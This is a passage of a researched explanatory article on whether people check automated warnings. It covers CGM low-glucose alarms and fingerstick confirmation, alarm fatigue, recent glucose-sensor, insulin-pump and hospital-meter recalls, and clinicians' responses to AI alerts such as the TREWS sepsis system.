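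Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped part of the check and five had opened all the information they needed. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of the four remembered a gas flow as normal when it had been much lower. The fifth knew that the data contradicted the aid but followed the aid anyway and could not clearly explain why. A fingerstick produces a single number, which is harder to overlook than a relationship between several gauges, but a log showing that a nurse did the test still doesn't prove that the nurse took in the result.

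In the two spacecraft experiments, about three-quarters of Bahner's students accepted a wrong diagnosis, compared with one in eight of Reichenbach's. The difference may be partly because Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only people who had passed a test of finding faults by hand. Percentages from such experiments therefore can't predict how many wearers or nurses will check an alarm, and the comparisons within each experiment are more useful.

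A weaker version of this training is to tell people about errors that have already happened. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* tested this with an AI system that helps choose job candidates. In one task, people who knew that the system had made errors clicked on detailed information an average of 22 times, compared with 15 for people told that they were responsible for the decision and 12 for a control group. Individuals varied so much that chance could explain part of these differences. The group that knew about the errors also spent about half as long on the overview page, so they may have shifted their attention to the details without checking for longer overall.

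Training for CGM wearers could include a real sensor error. An instructor could ask a new wearer to press on the sensor for a while and then compare its reading with a fingerstick. None of these studies tried this, but it would let people see a false low before one wakes them at night. Training for missed lows would be harder to do safely. Showing wearers a recording in which the sensor lagged behind falling glucose might help, though it would be more like being warned about a failure than experiencing one.

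### From the laboratory to a glucose alarm

The Berlin participants had a check that was always right. Manzey and colleagues leave open how much doubt a check must remove before people will bother to use it. A fingerstick usually removes most of the doubt, but not all. Under the international statement, a fingerstick can't cancel a low alarm, so nurses who follow it have less reason to test before treating than the participants had to click the check button.

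Equal penalties are another important difference. If people had lost 100 points for missing a bad container, far fewer in the first experiment would probably have ignored their alarms. The danger of a missed low should likewise make wearers reluctant to ignore an alarm, but it doesn't settle whether they should eat or test first. In the laboratory, responding directly took a couple of clicks and checking took eight seconds. Drinking juice kept on the bedside table is also quicker than doing a fingerstick, and it doesn't hurt, so wearers are similarly tempted to skip the check.

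Real behaviour roughly fits the experiments. In Manchester, where most of the tested sensor lows were false, a fingerstick accompanied 79% of all sensor lows. Half of the Dexcom users surveyed at home, whose alarms were probably true more often, said they would treat a low alert at night without testing. Both results resemble the second experiment, in which people checked most alarms at low PPVs and followed many without checking at a PPV of 0.9. The comparison is loose, since the Manchester children also had routine tests and the Dexcom users were describing what they would do.

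The participants were students who had never run a plant, and experts might behave differently. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers. Among very experienced readers it fell less, but still substantially, from 82% to 46%. Many people who have worn a CGM for years are experts of a kind, and they may also be better than the students at recognising a suspect alarm.

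Participants in the laboratory also saw several alarms a minute for about half an hour and had only five seconds to respond to each, whereas someone with a glucose sensor may have a few alarms a day for years. The students were awake and at the screen when the red light came on, while a sensor wearer may have to wake up before deciding anything.

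## Ignored alarms and lows that set off no alarm

A confirmation rule applies only when someone notices an alarm. It does nothing for a wearer who sleeps through the alarm, has silenced the phone, or has a sensor that reads normal during a real low. In a recent US survey, about three in ten adults said they often or always ignored their devices' alarms. In a ten-week European study, people did not report about two-thirds of the lows a sensor recorded. Even so, a randomised trial found that people spent less time low with a sensor that had alarms than with fingersticks.

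### Alarms that nobody answers

Nobody knows how many alarms the average child with a CGM gets, or whether more frequent alarms change how people respond, according to the 2025 review by Giza and colleagues. Yet they write that constant interruptions tend to make users unresponsive. The cry-wolf experiments make that plausible, but for CGM users it is closer to informed opinion than to measurement.

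Krakauer and colleagues expect most users to go below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) once or twice a day, and so to get one or two low alarms. Users also get other alarms. For *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026) surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes at a Californian health system. Some used a CGM alone, some also used an insulin pump they controlled themselves, and others had automated insulin delivery, in which software adjusts the pump based on the sensor readings.

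| Device | Alarms several times a day | Often or always ignore alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CGM only | 32% | 20% |
| CGM and manual pump | 35% | 28% |
| Automated insulin delivery | 49% | 36% |
| All | 43% | 31% |

The survey covered every kind of alarm, including those for high glucose, blocked tubing and lost signals, so the last column is not the share of people who ignore low alarms. Ignoring an alarm may also sometimes be sensible. A person whose pump has already cut off the insulin has less reason to act, and someone who has just drunk juice can disregard a repeat of the same alarm. Only 18% of the people invited responded, and those annoyed by their alarms may have been more likely to respond. Still, 71% of respondents said the alarms were often or always an important safety feature.

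Giza and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients responded to 29% of night alarms and parents woke to 37%. These are percentages of alarms, not lows, and many devices repeat an alarm until someone responds, so a person can miss several and still treat the low. If each alarm had an independent 29% chance of waking the wearer, three alarms would wake them 64% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because someone who sleeps through the first alarm is likely to be a heavy sleeper. In *Adolescents' and their parents' experiences of using a closed-loop system*, a 14-year-old describes not hearing the first bleeps and waking when they got louder.

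Sleeping through an alarm matters more when nobody else notices the low either. *Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* cites a 2010 study in which children and adults had lows on 8.5% of nights, lasting 81 minutes on average. Patients and their families failed to recognise almost half of these lows.

Requiring people to confirm alarms by fingerstick could make them less willing to respond, especially at night, when they would have to get out of bed and find a meter each time. Giza and colleagues suggest that the requirement adds to the inconvenience and may contribute to alarm fatigue, though they don't report measuring either effect.

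### Turning off the alarm or the sensor

Parents in two studies covered by *Experiences of Young People and Their Caregivers of Using Technology* said that glucose alarms disrupted school and that some children turned them off. Other users keep only the low alarm on at night, so they are interrupted less but still get the most urgent warning.

Taking off the sensor to avoid its alarms can also disable the pump's automatic protection against lows. Choudhary and Amiel describe a patient at King's College Hospital in London with impaired awareness and repeated severe lows. Her pump could stop insulin automatically when the sensor read low, but the alarms frustrated her so much that she did not use the sensor at night. Her fingersticks showed that she was still going below 4 mmol/L overnight, when she most needed the alarm and the insulin cut-off. She had also repeatedly declined advice to reduce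 her overnight insulin, so the alarms were not the whole problem.

Giza and colleagues call alarm fatigue the most common reason for giving up diabetes technology, but the figures are mixed. Alarm fatigue was the main reason for stopping a CGM in a study of 85 young people. In another group of children, described by Choudhary and Amiel, too many alarms came fourth at 27%, behind discomfort (42%), trouble inserting the sensor (33%) and adhesive problems (30%).

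Giza and colleagues also report discontinuation rates from 12% to 62%, but these rates do not all measure the same thing. The 62% rate, from 26 young people, is for giving up a pump's automatic mode because of sensor problems, including alarms. Better devices seem to have helped people keep their sensors on. By 2018, sensor use in trials had risen from about 60% to above 90%, according to Choudhary and Amiel, although trial volunteers are more motivated than most patients.

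### Alerts that the phone does not deliver

A wearer can also miss an alarm without having chosen to. The FDA (2025) warned that some people had not received or heard alerts from diabetes apps on their phones. It listed several causes:

- "Do not disturb" or a similar mode blocks the alert.
- The phone puts an unused app into "deep sleep".
- Wireless earphones or a car's audio system change the volume or prevent delivery.
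- An update to the phone's operating system is incompatible with the app.

According to the American Hospital Association's summary (2025), users in some reports thought they had set up the alerts correctly. Some of these failures may have contributed to severe lows or deaths. The warning shows that the problem exists, but it includes no count of cases and no estimate of how often alerts fail.

The FDA advises users to check their alert settings at least once a month, and after updating their phone or adding an accessory. It also advises them to turn off automatic updates until the manufacturer confirms that the app works with the new version. Because the monthly settings check doesn't depend on an alarm, it can find a muted phone before the next low, whereas a rule for confirming alarms would leave the phone muted indefinitely.

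### Depending on the alarm to notice a low

Many wearers have good reason to rely on the alarm. Most of the interviewed adolescents who used automated insulin delivery were confident that the system would stop insulin and wake them if they went low. Their parents liked that they could look at the glucose graph at night without waking the child for a fingerstick. Parents and adolescents both slept better, but they also gave up a test that could have found a sensor error.

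Relying on the alarm can also leave people unsure what a low feels like. Berry and colleagues explain that an alarm often sounds at a higher glucose level than the one at which the wearer's symptoms begin. Someone who always eats at 4.0 mmol/L may rarely get low enough to start shaking. Doctors call this help from the device "technological awareness". It can make impaired awareness harder to diagnose, because the standard questionnaires ask about symptoms that people may no longer have the chance to notice.

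That does not mean alarms weaken the body's own warning symptoms. A good alarm might even protect them, because avoiding lows can help restore symptoms. But Choudhary and Amiel found that, as of 2018, no device had been shown to restore awareness, and devices protected people only while they wore the sensor. In the IN CONTROL trial of people with impaired awareness, a CGM reduced severe lows, but the benefit disappeared when participants returned to their previous monitoring.

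The sensor itself also misses some lows. In *Accuracy and Safety of Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring*, arm sensors detected 88.8% of lows at the 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) setting and 75.8% at 55 mg/dL (3.1 mmol/L), so they missed about one in nine and one in four, respectively. The second figure is less serious than it suggests, because a sensor that reads 62 when blood glucose is 53 misses the urgent low but would still set off an alarm at 70. Misses were much more common among the Manchester children.

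### Lows that people notice and lows that sensors record

A missed alarm matters less if the wearer can feel the low. In *The relationship between sensor-detected hypoglycemia and patient-reported hypoglycemia*, Divilly, Martine-Edith and colleagues (2024) tested how often people notice lows. Their study, Hypo-METRICS, followed 597 adults on insulin in five European countries who had all had a low in the previous three months. For ten weeks, they wore a sensor whose readings they could not see, continued their usual fingersticks or use of their own CGM, and used a phone app to record each low they noticed. The researchers counted a sensor low and a reported low as the same event if they occurred within an hour of each other.

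| | Type 1 diabetes | Type 2 diabetes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor lows under 3.9 mmol/L that nobody reported | 61% | 76% | 65% |
| Sensor lows under 3.0 mmol/L that nobody reported | 55% | 71% | 59% |
| Reported lows with no matching sensor low | 37% | 58% | 43% |

Cigler, El-Hakouni and Mecani (2026), in *Exploring the gap between sensor-detected (SDH) and person-reported hypoglycaemia (PRH)*, examined the Austrian participants more closely, 50 of whom answered a questionnaire. In this group, 68% of sensor-detected lows under 3.9 mmol/L occurred without symptoms, as did 59% of those under 3.0. These percentages count episodes, not people, so they don't show how many participants had lost their warning symptoms. Twenty-eight of the 50 said they sometimes or often had symptoms of a low when their glucose was 3.9 or higher.

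The main study's 65% is an uncertain estimate of how many lows people fail to feel. It may be an overestimate, because some participants with unreported lows may have felt shaky and forgotten to record it, or the hidden sensor may have read falsely low. It could also be an underestimate, because participants reported some lows that they discovered only from an alarm or a fingerstick.

The results also don't show that most participants had impaired awareness, which questionnaires found in only 21% of those with type 1 diabetes and 27% of those with type 2. Even a person with healthy responses may feel nothing at 3.7 mmol/L, because symptoms normally start at a lower level. The unreported lows under 3.0 are more worrying, although serious harm was rare. The study recorded nearly 29,000 sensor lows and 22 severe ones in just over 100 person-years.

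### When symptoms and sensor agree but are both wrong

Given these figures, wearers are likely to differ in how they apply rules that require a fingerstick only when symptoms and readings disagree. Suppose the sensor shows 3.6 mmol/L and the wearer feels fine. That is a disagreement, but most lows cause no symptoms, so feeling fine is weak evidence that the sensor is wrong. A wearer who followed the rule literally would test after most low readings, while one who had learned that lows without symptoms are normal might stop testing and just eat.

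The rule is more useful when the wearer feels low and the sensor reads 5.0, although the fingerstick will often show that they don't need sugar. Cigler and colleagues' respondents attributed these symptoms to falling glucose, fear of lows, or a body accustomed to high glucose. Divilly and colleagues found no link between average glucose and the share of reported lows that the sensor did not show, which counts against the last explanation.

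The rule fails when blood glucose is low but the sensor reads normal and the wearer feels well, because the wearer sees no mismatch that would prompt a test. Multiplying the 11% of lows that the G7 missed by the 61% that people with type 1 diabetes did not report gives a rough estimate that this happens in about 7% of lows, or one in 15. The true share could be well above or below this, because the two figures come from different studies and the calculation assumes that sensors miss felt and unfelt lows equally often.

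Some instructions are broader. The protocol *Can flash glucose monitoring improve glucose management*, for an Australian trial in type 2 diabetes, tells participants to do a fingerstick when readings or alerts do not match their symptoms or expectations. Including expectations is useful because someone who has taken a full dose of insulin and then skipped the meal has reason to doubt a steady 6.0, even if they feel well.

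Scheduled fingersticks can also find these lows, but most would find nothing. In Hypo-METRICS, the typical participant with type 1 diabetes had glucose below 3.9 mmol/L for 4.5% of the time. If a sensor missed 11% of that time, about one randomly timed test in 200 would reveal a missed low. Testing before a long drive, or at bedtime after hard exercise, makes more sense than testing at random, because the risk of a low or the harm from missing one is greater then.

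### Whether alarms reduce time spent low

Despite these failures, sensors with alarms appear to reduce lows overall. The best evidence in Krakauer and colleagues' review is a randomised trial in 156 people with type 1 diabetes. Those using a FreeStyle Libre 2, which has optional alarms, spent 43 fewer minutes a day below range than those using fingersticks. The trial does not separate the effect of the alarm from the effect of seeing readings all day. Nor does HypoDE, in which clinicians set alarm levels for each participant, according to *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance*.

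Studies of people switching from the original Libre, which had no alarms, to the Libre 2 come closer. All three studies in the next table found that people spent less time with low glucose after switching.

| People who switched | Time below 3.9 mmol/L |
|---|---|
| 38 adults, after 4 weeks | Fell from 6.2% to 3.4% |
| 108 people prone to lows or afraid of them, after 12 weeks | Fell from 4.5% to 2.3% |
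| 672 adults, after 12 months | Fell by 1.0 percentage point |

None of these studies had a comparison group, so, as in COACH, part of the fall might have happened anyway, especially among the 108. Each person's sensor changed along with the alarms, and a new model that read slightly higher would show less time with low glucose even if blood glucose had stayed the same.

Sehgal, Elbalshy and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Do-It-Yourself Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring on Glycemic Variables*, avoided both problems. Adults in New Zealand wore the original Libre for eight weeks with an add-on transmitter and eight weeks without it, in random order. The transmitter sent readings and alarms to a phone and smartwatch. Among the 52 who finished, time below 3.9 mmol/L was 3.9% with alarms and 3.8% without. The confidence interval ruled out a difference of more than about one percentage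 point, or 15 minutes a day, in either direction. Participants spent fairly little time low to begin with, so the trial is weaker evidence about people with frequent lows. They were more satisfied with their treatment when they had the alarms.

The alarm threshold may matter as well. Giza and colleagues report that a threshold of about 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) cuts time spent low by more than half in most cases, and that 75 mg/dL (4.2 mmol/L) was the best setting for keeping it under 1% of the day. An earlier alarm gives the wearer more time to eat, but the researchers warn that higher thresholds do not necessarily improve control, because people ignore the extra alarms.

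People can also reduce lows without depending on an alarm. In HypoCOMPaSS, a trial of 96 people with impaired awareness, severe lows fell sharply whether or not participants had a CGM. Choudhary and Amiel report that the benefit has been attributed to the short education course and weekly support that everyone received. They also cite courses in adjusting insulin that restored awareness in up to 40% of people who had lost it. People who regain their symptoms can still notice a low when the phone is muted or the sensor is wrong.

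## Device failures, and what a check could have caught

In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could read falsely low for long periods. By 7 January 2026, it had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. A fingerstick could have exposed such a sensor, even when no alarm was sounding. A rule requiring fingersticks only for low readings would not have caught the sensors Abbott recalled in 2024 for reading too high. Fingersticks were also of limited use in two recalls in 2026. In one, they could not show whether an insulin pump's blockage alarm was false, and in the other, a hospital meter could put a correct result in the wrong patient's record.

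### The Libre 3 recall

Abbott found the fault in its own testing and traced it to one of several production lines. Abbott (2025) put the number of US sensors from that line at about 3 million and estimated that half had already expired or been used, so the warning came too late for anyone who had already worn a faulty one. The company told people to enter their sensor's serial number on a website, throw away any affected sensor and request a free replacement.

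By 14 November 2025, according to the FDA's first alert, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide, with 57 of the injuries (8%) and none of the deaths in the US. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* later gave a figure of 860 injuries, without a US share. News of the recall may have prompted people to report older injuries, so the extra 124 did not necessarily happen after mid-November. The agency put the recall in its most serious class in February 2026.

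The 57 US injuries amount to about one per 26,000 sensors that had expired or been worn. The risk from a faulty sensor must have been higher, because only some sensors from the line were faulty and people don't report every injury. Abbott did not say how many were faulty or how many it had sold in other countries, so we can't tell why the US share was so small.

The reports do not show whether the injured people had checked their readings with a fingerstick. They don't prove that the fault caused each injury or death, and Abbott called the events only "potentially associated" with the fault. People with diabetes can develop dangerously high glucose because of an infection or a missed dose, and some would have done so while wearing a properly working sensor from that production line.

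Skipping the fingerstick would not always have been careless. The FDA describes these sensors as intended to replace blood tests for treatment decisions. Its notice repeats Abbott's advice to use a meter when readings don't match symptoms or expectations. A wearer who noticed no mismatch could have followed that advice and still acted on false readings for days.

### Why a lasting false low is hard to notice

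When someone lies on a sensor, the graph drops suddenly and then recovers, which is a clue that the reading was wrong, but a sensor that reads too low all day doesn't produce this pattern. Abbott and the FDA did not publish the size of the error, so the next table uses a hypothetical sensor that always reads 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL) too low.

| Time | Blood glucose (mmol/L) | Sensor reading (mmol/L) | What the wearer may do | Rule that would require a fingerstick |
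|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before breakfast | 7.4 | 3.4 | Drink juice when the low alarm sounds | Confirm every low reading |
| Half an hour later | 10.5 | 6.5 | Conclude that the juice worked | None |
| Before lunch | 12.0 | 8.0 | Take too little insulin | Test before every dose |
| Bedtime | 9.0 | 5.0 | Eat a snack to avoid a low overnight | Test every night at bedtime |

The sensor sets off a low alarm only once, but it misleads the wearer all day. After the juice, the reading rises just as it would after a real low, so the treatment seems to have worked. The *REPLACE-BG* trial told its sensor-only group to test after treating a low if the reading had not begun to rise, and that rule would have missed this fault. A high alarm would not help much either, because one set at 13.9 mmol/L would stay silent until blood glucose reached 17.9.

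Symptoms are a poor guide too, since people often feel well at a reading of 3.4 even when the low is real. High glucose causes thirst, tiredness and frequent urination, but these can build up slowly and are easy to blame on something else.

Knowing what reading to expect is more useful. If a wearer's glucose usually reads about 9 after breakfast, and a new sensor shows 5 three mornings in a row after the same meal and dose, a sensor error is a more likely explanation than a sudden change in the body. Someone wearing their first sensor has no such pattern to compare the readings with.

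The FDA warns that falsely low readings over an extended period may also lead people to skip or delay insulin. For a person with type 1 diabetes, missing or delaying insulin can cause ketoacidosis. Some people connect these sensors to pumps that adjust insulin doses automatically, so a falsely low reading can cut off insulin they need without any decision on their part.

### When a fingerstick would have exposed the fault

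At any of the four times in the table, a fingerstick would have shown a gap of 4 mmol/L, far more than ordinary meter error. The benefit depends on what the wearer does next. Someone who sees 7.4 on the meter and 3.4 on the sensor may assume that lying on the sensor caused the low reading, and skip the juice. That deals with one false alarm, but the same sensor will still read too low at lunch. A second fingerstick later in the morning, with glucose steady and nothing pressing on the sensor, would show that the error had lasted. The wearer should then replace the sensor.

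Libre 3 sensors, unlike the older Dexcom models, need no calibration tests, so a person can wear one for its full two weeks without ever checking its readings against a meter.

Lasting faults also change the calculation in the first section, which treated each alarm separately. At a PPV of 87%, checking first was 0.7 worse on average than eating at once. Suppose that one sensor in 1,000 has a lasting fault, and that finding it prevents harm worth *H* on the same scale. Checking then has an extra average benefit of *H*/1,000, which outweighs the 0.7 if *H* is more than 700, compared with the 500 assumed for leaving a true low untreated. Two weeks of missed insulin could plausibly be that harmful.

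Most of this gain comes from the first check on each sensor. Once a fingerstick has roughly agreed with the sensor, a lasting fault is much less likely, and checking the next ten alarms adds little. The recall therefore supports testing at a new sensor's first low alarm more than testing at every alarm. Neither Abbott nor the FDA said whether the faulty sensors were wrong from the start. If the error could develop later, another test halfway through the two weeks would make sense.

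### Sensors that read too high

In July 2024 Abbott recalled sensors with the opposite fault. Abbott (2024) said a small number of Libre 3 sensors from three lots could read falsely high, which might lead people to take insulin they did not need. It had distributed them in the US in the first half of May, about ten weeks before the recall, so many people had probably finished wearing theirs. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* records two injuries and no deaths and warns that the fault could cause severe hypoglycaemia.

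A falsely high reading can cause low glucose and then hide it. Suppose a sensor reads 5 mmol/L (90 mg/dL) too high. The wearer's glucose is 7.0, but the display shows 12.0, so they take insulin to bring it down. Their glucose falls to 3.0 while the display shows a normal-looking 8.0. A rule to confirm low readings would never apply, because this sensor could not show a reading as low as the 3.9 threshold even if blood glucose were zero.

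US labels required a fingerstick before insulin until 2016, and doing one here would have prevented the low. The international hospital statement would not require a test for a reading of 12.0, because its upper limit is 15.0, but its extra tests during a sensor's first 24 hours would probably find an error this large.

Abbott advised wearers to check by fingerstick if their symptoms did not match the reading or they suspected an error. That would help a wearer who felt symptoms of low glucose, but someone with impaired awareness of those symptoms would need the routine fingerstick before taking insulin.

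A false high can lead to a needless dose of insulin, which can cause a dangerous low within hours. The 2024 recall involved a small number of sensors, so the difference between two injuries and 860 does not mean that false highs are safer.

### Pumps that stopped insulin after a false alarm

The Tandem Mobi insulin pump sounds an alarm when it detects an occlusion, a blockage that stops insulin reaching the body. Some of these pumps raised the alarm when nothing was blocked. The pump then suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a report of the FDA's notice of 25 November. By 28 October 2026 the manufacturer, Tandem Diabetes Care, had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem. It is removing certain pumps and has sent new instructions to users of the others.

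Ignoring a false low alarm from a glucose sensor does no harm, but these pumps stop delivering insulin after a blockage alarm, even a false one, until the user responds. Pumps deliver only fast-acting insulin, so little remains in the body after a few hours, and someone who sleeps through the alarm may wake with very high glucose. The pump users in the Californian survey commonly ignored alarms, which is dangerous with a pump of this kind.

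A fingerstick can't show whether the blockage is real. Right after the alarm, glucose may be a normal 7 mmol/L whether or not there is a blockage. If it has risen to 15 mmol/L three hours later, the user probably needs insulin, but the cause could be a real blockage or a pump that stopped for no reason. To tell these apart, the user would have to inspect or replace the tubing and see whether the alarm came back. Ticong (2026), in *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall*, points out that patients need to know when an alarm could mean a problem with the pump itself.

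Monitoring glucose still protects people from the consequences of a pump fault. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* covers a separate fault in the same model, which wrongly detected a motor failure. It told users to silence the alarm promptly, switch to their backup method of taking insulin and check their blood sugar regularly. With either fault, a working glucose sensor would eventually warn of rising glucose, but the user would still have to hear the pump or the sensor and act.

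People who get repeated false blockage alarms might also learn to press the button and go back to sleep. Pressing it restarts the insulin if the alarm was false. If the tubing is blocked, no insulin gets through, although the pump will probably sound again.

### A hospital meter that could record the wrong patient

Hospital confirmation rules depend on meters such as the StatStrip, made by Nova Biomedical. Before a test, the nurse scans a barcode that identifies the patient. Nova Biomedical's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (July 2026) warned that the latest model, the Gen 2.0, could still show the previous patient's details after a scan. If the nurse accepted them, the meter assigned the new result to the previous patient. The fault did not affect the glucose measurement.

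Nova had then received no reports of serious harm and called the problem rare relative to the number of meters in use. OSUWMC's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026), a memo to staff at Ohio State University's medical center, cited 24 customer reports, none from its own hospital. By October, Nova Biomedical (2026) was warning publicly that the mix-up could delay treatment, leave a patient untreated or lead staff to give insulin to someone who did not need it.

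Suppose a sensor alarm sounds for patient A and the nurse gets a fingerstick result of 2.9 mmol/L, while the screen still shows patient B's name. The nurse is beside A and gives A juice, so the check has worked. But the 2.9 goes into B's record, and a doctor reading it later may cut B's insulin. A's record shows no low, so nobody reduces the dose that caused it. The danger is greatest when the person making the decision is not at the bedside.

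Repeating the fingerstick would not reveal that the first result was recorded under the wrong patient's name, because the reading itself was correct. Sensors and meters measure glucose largely independently, but that does not protect against this kind of error. A hospital that validates sensors against the fingersticks in its electronic records could also reject an accurate sensor because the fingerstick came from someone else.

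As a temporary remedy, Nova Biomedical told staff to compare the name on the screen with the scanned patient after every scan, and to stop using the meter if the two differed. This check takes seconds, but the names will nearly always match, and the laboratory experiments suggest that people with other work to do may stop looking closely at a system that is usually right. When the FDA put the recall in its most serious class, it also advised hospitals with another meter available to use it until Nova fixes the software, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a report of the agency's update of 30 October. One sentence of the update seems to limit this advice to meters that have shown the defect.

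StatStrip meters had an earlier, different record-keeping fault. According to the FDA's *Glucose and Glucose/Ketone Meter Correction*, a meter could send an incorrect result to the hospital's records if a nurse opened the screen of past results while the meter was still sending a new one. Nova corrected the software in 2024 and knew of no injuries. It told hospitals they probably could not identify or correct the wrong results already in their records.

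## Whether clinicians check AI-generated warnings

Clinicians check many AI warnings, but few of their checks are as good as a fingerstick. At five US hospitals, they evaluated 89% of the alerts from an AI system that monitors patients for sepsis. Staff at another health system reportedly acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a less accurate system. When researchers planted errors in AI advice, many doctors followed the wrong advice. In one experiment, they did so even though the evidence was on the screen. Pathologists whose AI system was right 98% of the time were rarely misled.

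### What a check would be

A fingerstick is a good check on a low-glucose alarm because it is independent, quick and usually accurate, and because the patient's glucose is already either low or not when the alarm sounds. Most AI warnings lack a check that meets all of these conditions.

| Warning | Available check | Time needed | Accuracy of the check | Does the answer exist yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
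| Low-glucose alarm | Fingerstick | A minute or two at home, about five on a ward | Usually good | Yes |
| Forecast of a low | A later fingerstick | As long as the forecast looks ahead | Good, unless the wearer eats first | No |
| Sepsis alert | Examination and blood tests | Minutes to days | Moderate, since no single test settles it | Not always |
| AI reading of a scan or slide | A second look at the same image, or sometimes a biopsy | Minutes, or days for a biopsy | Depends on the reader | Yes |
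| AI diagnosis with cited sources | Reading the sources | Minutes | Depends on whether the sources settle the question | Usually |

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A doctor who gets a sepsis alert has to weigh the patient's temperature, blood pressure, breathing and blood tests. A blood culture, which tests for bacteria, takes a day or more and can come back negative in a patient who has sepsis. Even researchers who review the full record afterwards disagree on how best to decide who had it.

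When software flags something on a scan, there is already a right answer to check for, but the check is less independent than a fingerstick. The doctor looks at the same image that the software analysed, so a poor image can lead both to the wrong answer. A doctor who has already seen the software's answer may also find it hard to judge the image without being influenced by it.

### Forecasts of low glucose

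A glucose forecast is harder to check than a current reading because the predicted low has not happened yet. Shao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization of a Deep Learning Model for Continuous Glucose Monitoring–Based Hypoglycemia Prediction*, describe how difficult it is to predict lows without setting off too many false alarms. They studied a type of neural network that reads glucose values in order and retains information from earlier ones. A small study of Europeans with type 1 diabetes had suggested that it predicted lows better than older machine-learning methods. Such models often do worse on people unlike those in their training data, so a model's PPV in one group may not hold in another.

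A fingerstick can expose some bad glucose forecasts, but it can't confirm that a predicted low will happen. Suppose the sensor reading is 5.0 mmol/L and falling by 0.07 a minute, and the software predicts a low of 2.9 in half an hour. A fingerstick result of 5.1 would confirm the starting point, but the low may never come if the fall slows down. A result of 7.5 would be more useful, because it would show that the forecast started from a wrong reading.

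Testing twice doesn't help much. After ten minutes, glucose should have dropped by 0.7. But a meter that only just meets the international standard can be wrong by 0.8 on either reading, so the two results could differ by 0.7 even if glucose hasn't changed. The sensor takes a reading every few minutes, so it probably shows the direction of change more reliably, but it is the device the wearer is trying to check.

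Waiting half an hour would show whether the forecast was right, but would leave no time to prevent a low. If the wearer eats instead and their glucose levels off at 4.5, nobody can tell whether the food prevented a low or the forecast was wrong. A wearer who always eats could use the software for years without learning how often it is right. Researchers avoid this problem by running forecasts on stored glucose data, or by hiding the forecasts from the wearer.

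Some models predict much further ahead. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of machine learning–based prediction models for hypoglycemia in Chinese patients*, reviewed 13 studies of models for people with diabetes. On average, 25% of the patients in those studies had hypoglycaemia, so the models' PPV would probably be lower on a ward where hypoglycaemia is less common.

*Implementing Explainable Machine Learning Models for Practical Prediction of Early Neonatal Hypoglycemia* describes how doctors could use a model to identify newborns at high risk of low blood sugar shortly after delivery, then treat them preventively or monitor them more closely. A newborn's first low typically comes within hours or days of birth, so a normal blood test in the first hour would not refute the warning. The model also shows how much each risk factor added to the baby's score, so a doctor can at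 least check that the record has those factors right. The researchers expect fewer blood tests overall, which would spare babies pain and infection but also remove some of the tests that could have found the lows the model missed.

### Sepsis alerts that ask for an answer

The best record of how clinicians respond to AI alerts comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins researchers built to detect sepsis from patients' electronic records. A clinician who opens an alert sees the system's analysis and can record whether they think the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports two years of results from five hospitals, covering 469,419 patient visits.

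| Response to TREWS alerts | Share |
|---|---|
| Evaluated within 1 hour | 53% of 31,591 alerts |
| Evaluated within 3 hours | 73% of alerts |
| Evaluated at any time | 89% of alerts |
| Confirmed as sepsis | 38% of evaluated alerts |

Clinicians evaluated about 2.6 alerts for each one they confirmed, just as staff in Manchester did 2.6 fingersticks for each low they confirmed. But the checks took far longer, and more than a quarter of the alerts were still unevaluated after three hours. That delay would make a glucose alarm useless, and it is slow even for sepsis.

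A clinician's opinion is also a weaker test than a fingerstick. The researchers later applied a definition of sepsis to the patients' full records. Clinicians had confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts for patients who met the definition and about 25% of those for patients who did not. Roughly half of the alerts they confirmed were for patients who did not meet it. Not all of this disagreement is clinician error, because the definition is imperfect and a patient who did not have sepsis at the time of the alert may have developed it the next day.

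The hospitals made the alerts easier to confirm by delaying them. After feedback from clinicians, the designers had the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone, so clinicians had something to find. The delay also made the alerts less of a forecast, because the damage was already measurable when they sounded.

### Who gets a quick answer

Among patients with sepsis, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when the alert was dismissed or went unanswered, after researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a later study of 6,877 TREWS patients also linked the alerts to lower mortality.

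Neither comparison was randomised, and the patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed probably differed from the rest. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a true alert if the patient was younger, lacked the usual symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. An alert is easy to confirm when the patient has a fever and an obvious infection, and such a patient would probably have got antibiotics quickly without it. Some doctors may have decided to treat before they clicked "confirm". Statistical adjustment can remove only differences that appear in the records.

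The dismissals are worrying in themselves. Clinicians dismissed the alert for 712 (29%) of 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alert they had evaluated within three hours. All 2,463 received antibiotics for at least four days, or until they died or moved to another hospital. Clinicians checked the 712 patients promptly, but either missed the sepsis or dismissed the alert before sepsis developed.

Clinicians dismissed more true alerts in the evening and at night, when fewer staff may have been dealing with more patients. They also answered fewer alerts promptly after a day with many alerts. Both patterns fit the Berlin experiments, in which people with an extra task checked less. Emergency department staff are also busy, but they were among the most likely to answer promptly. So were people who had recently handled another TREWS alert, perhaps because they had learned how to use the screen.

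### An alert that repeated what doctors suspected

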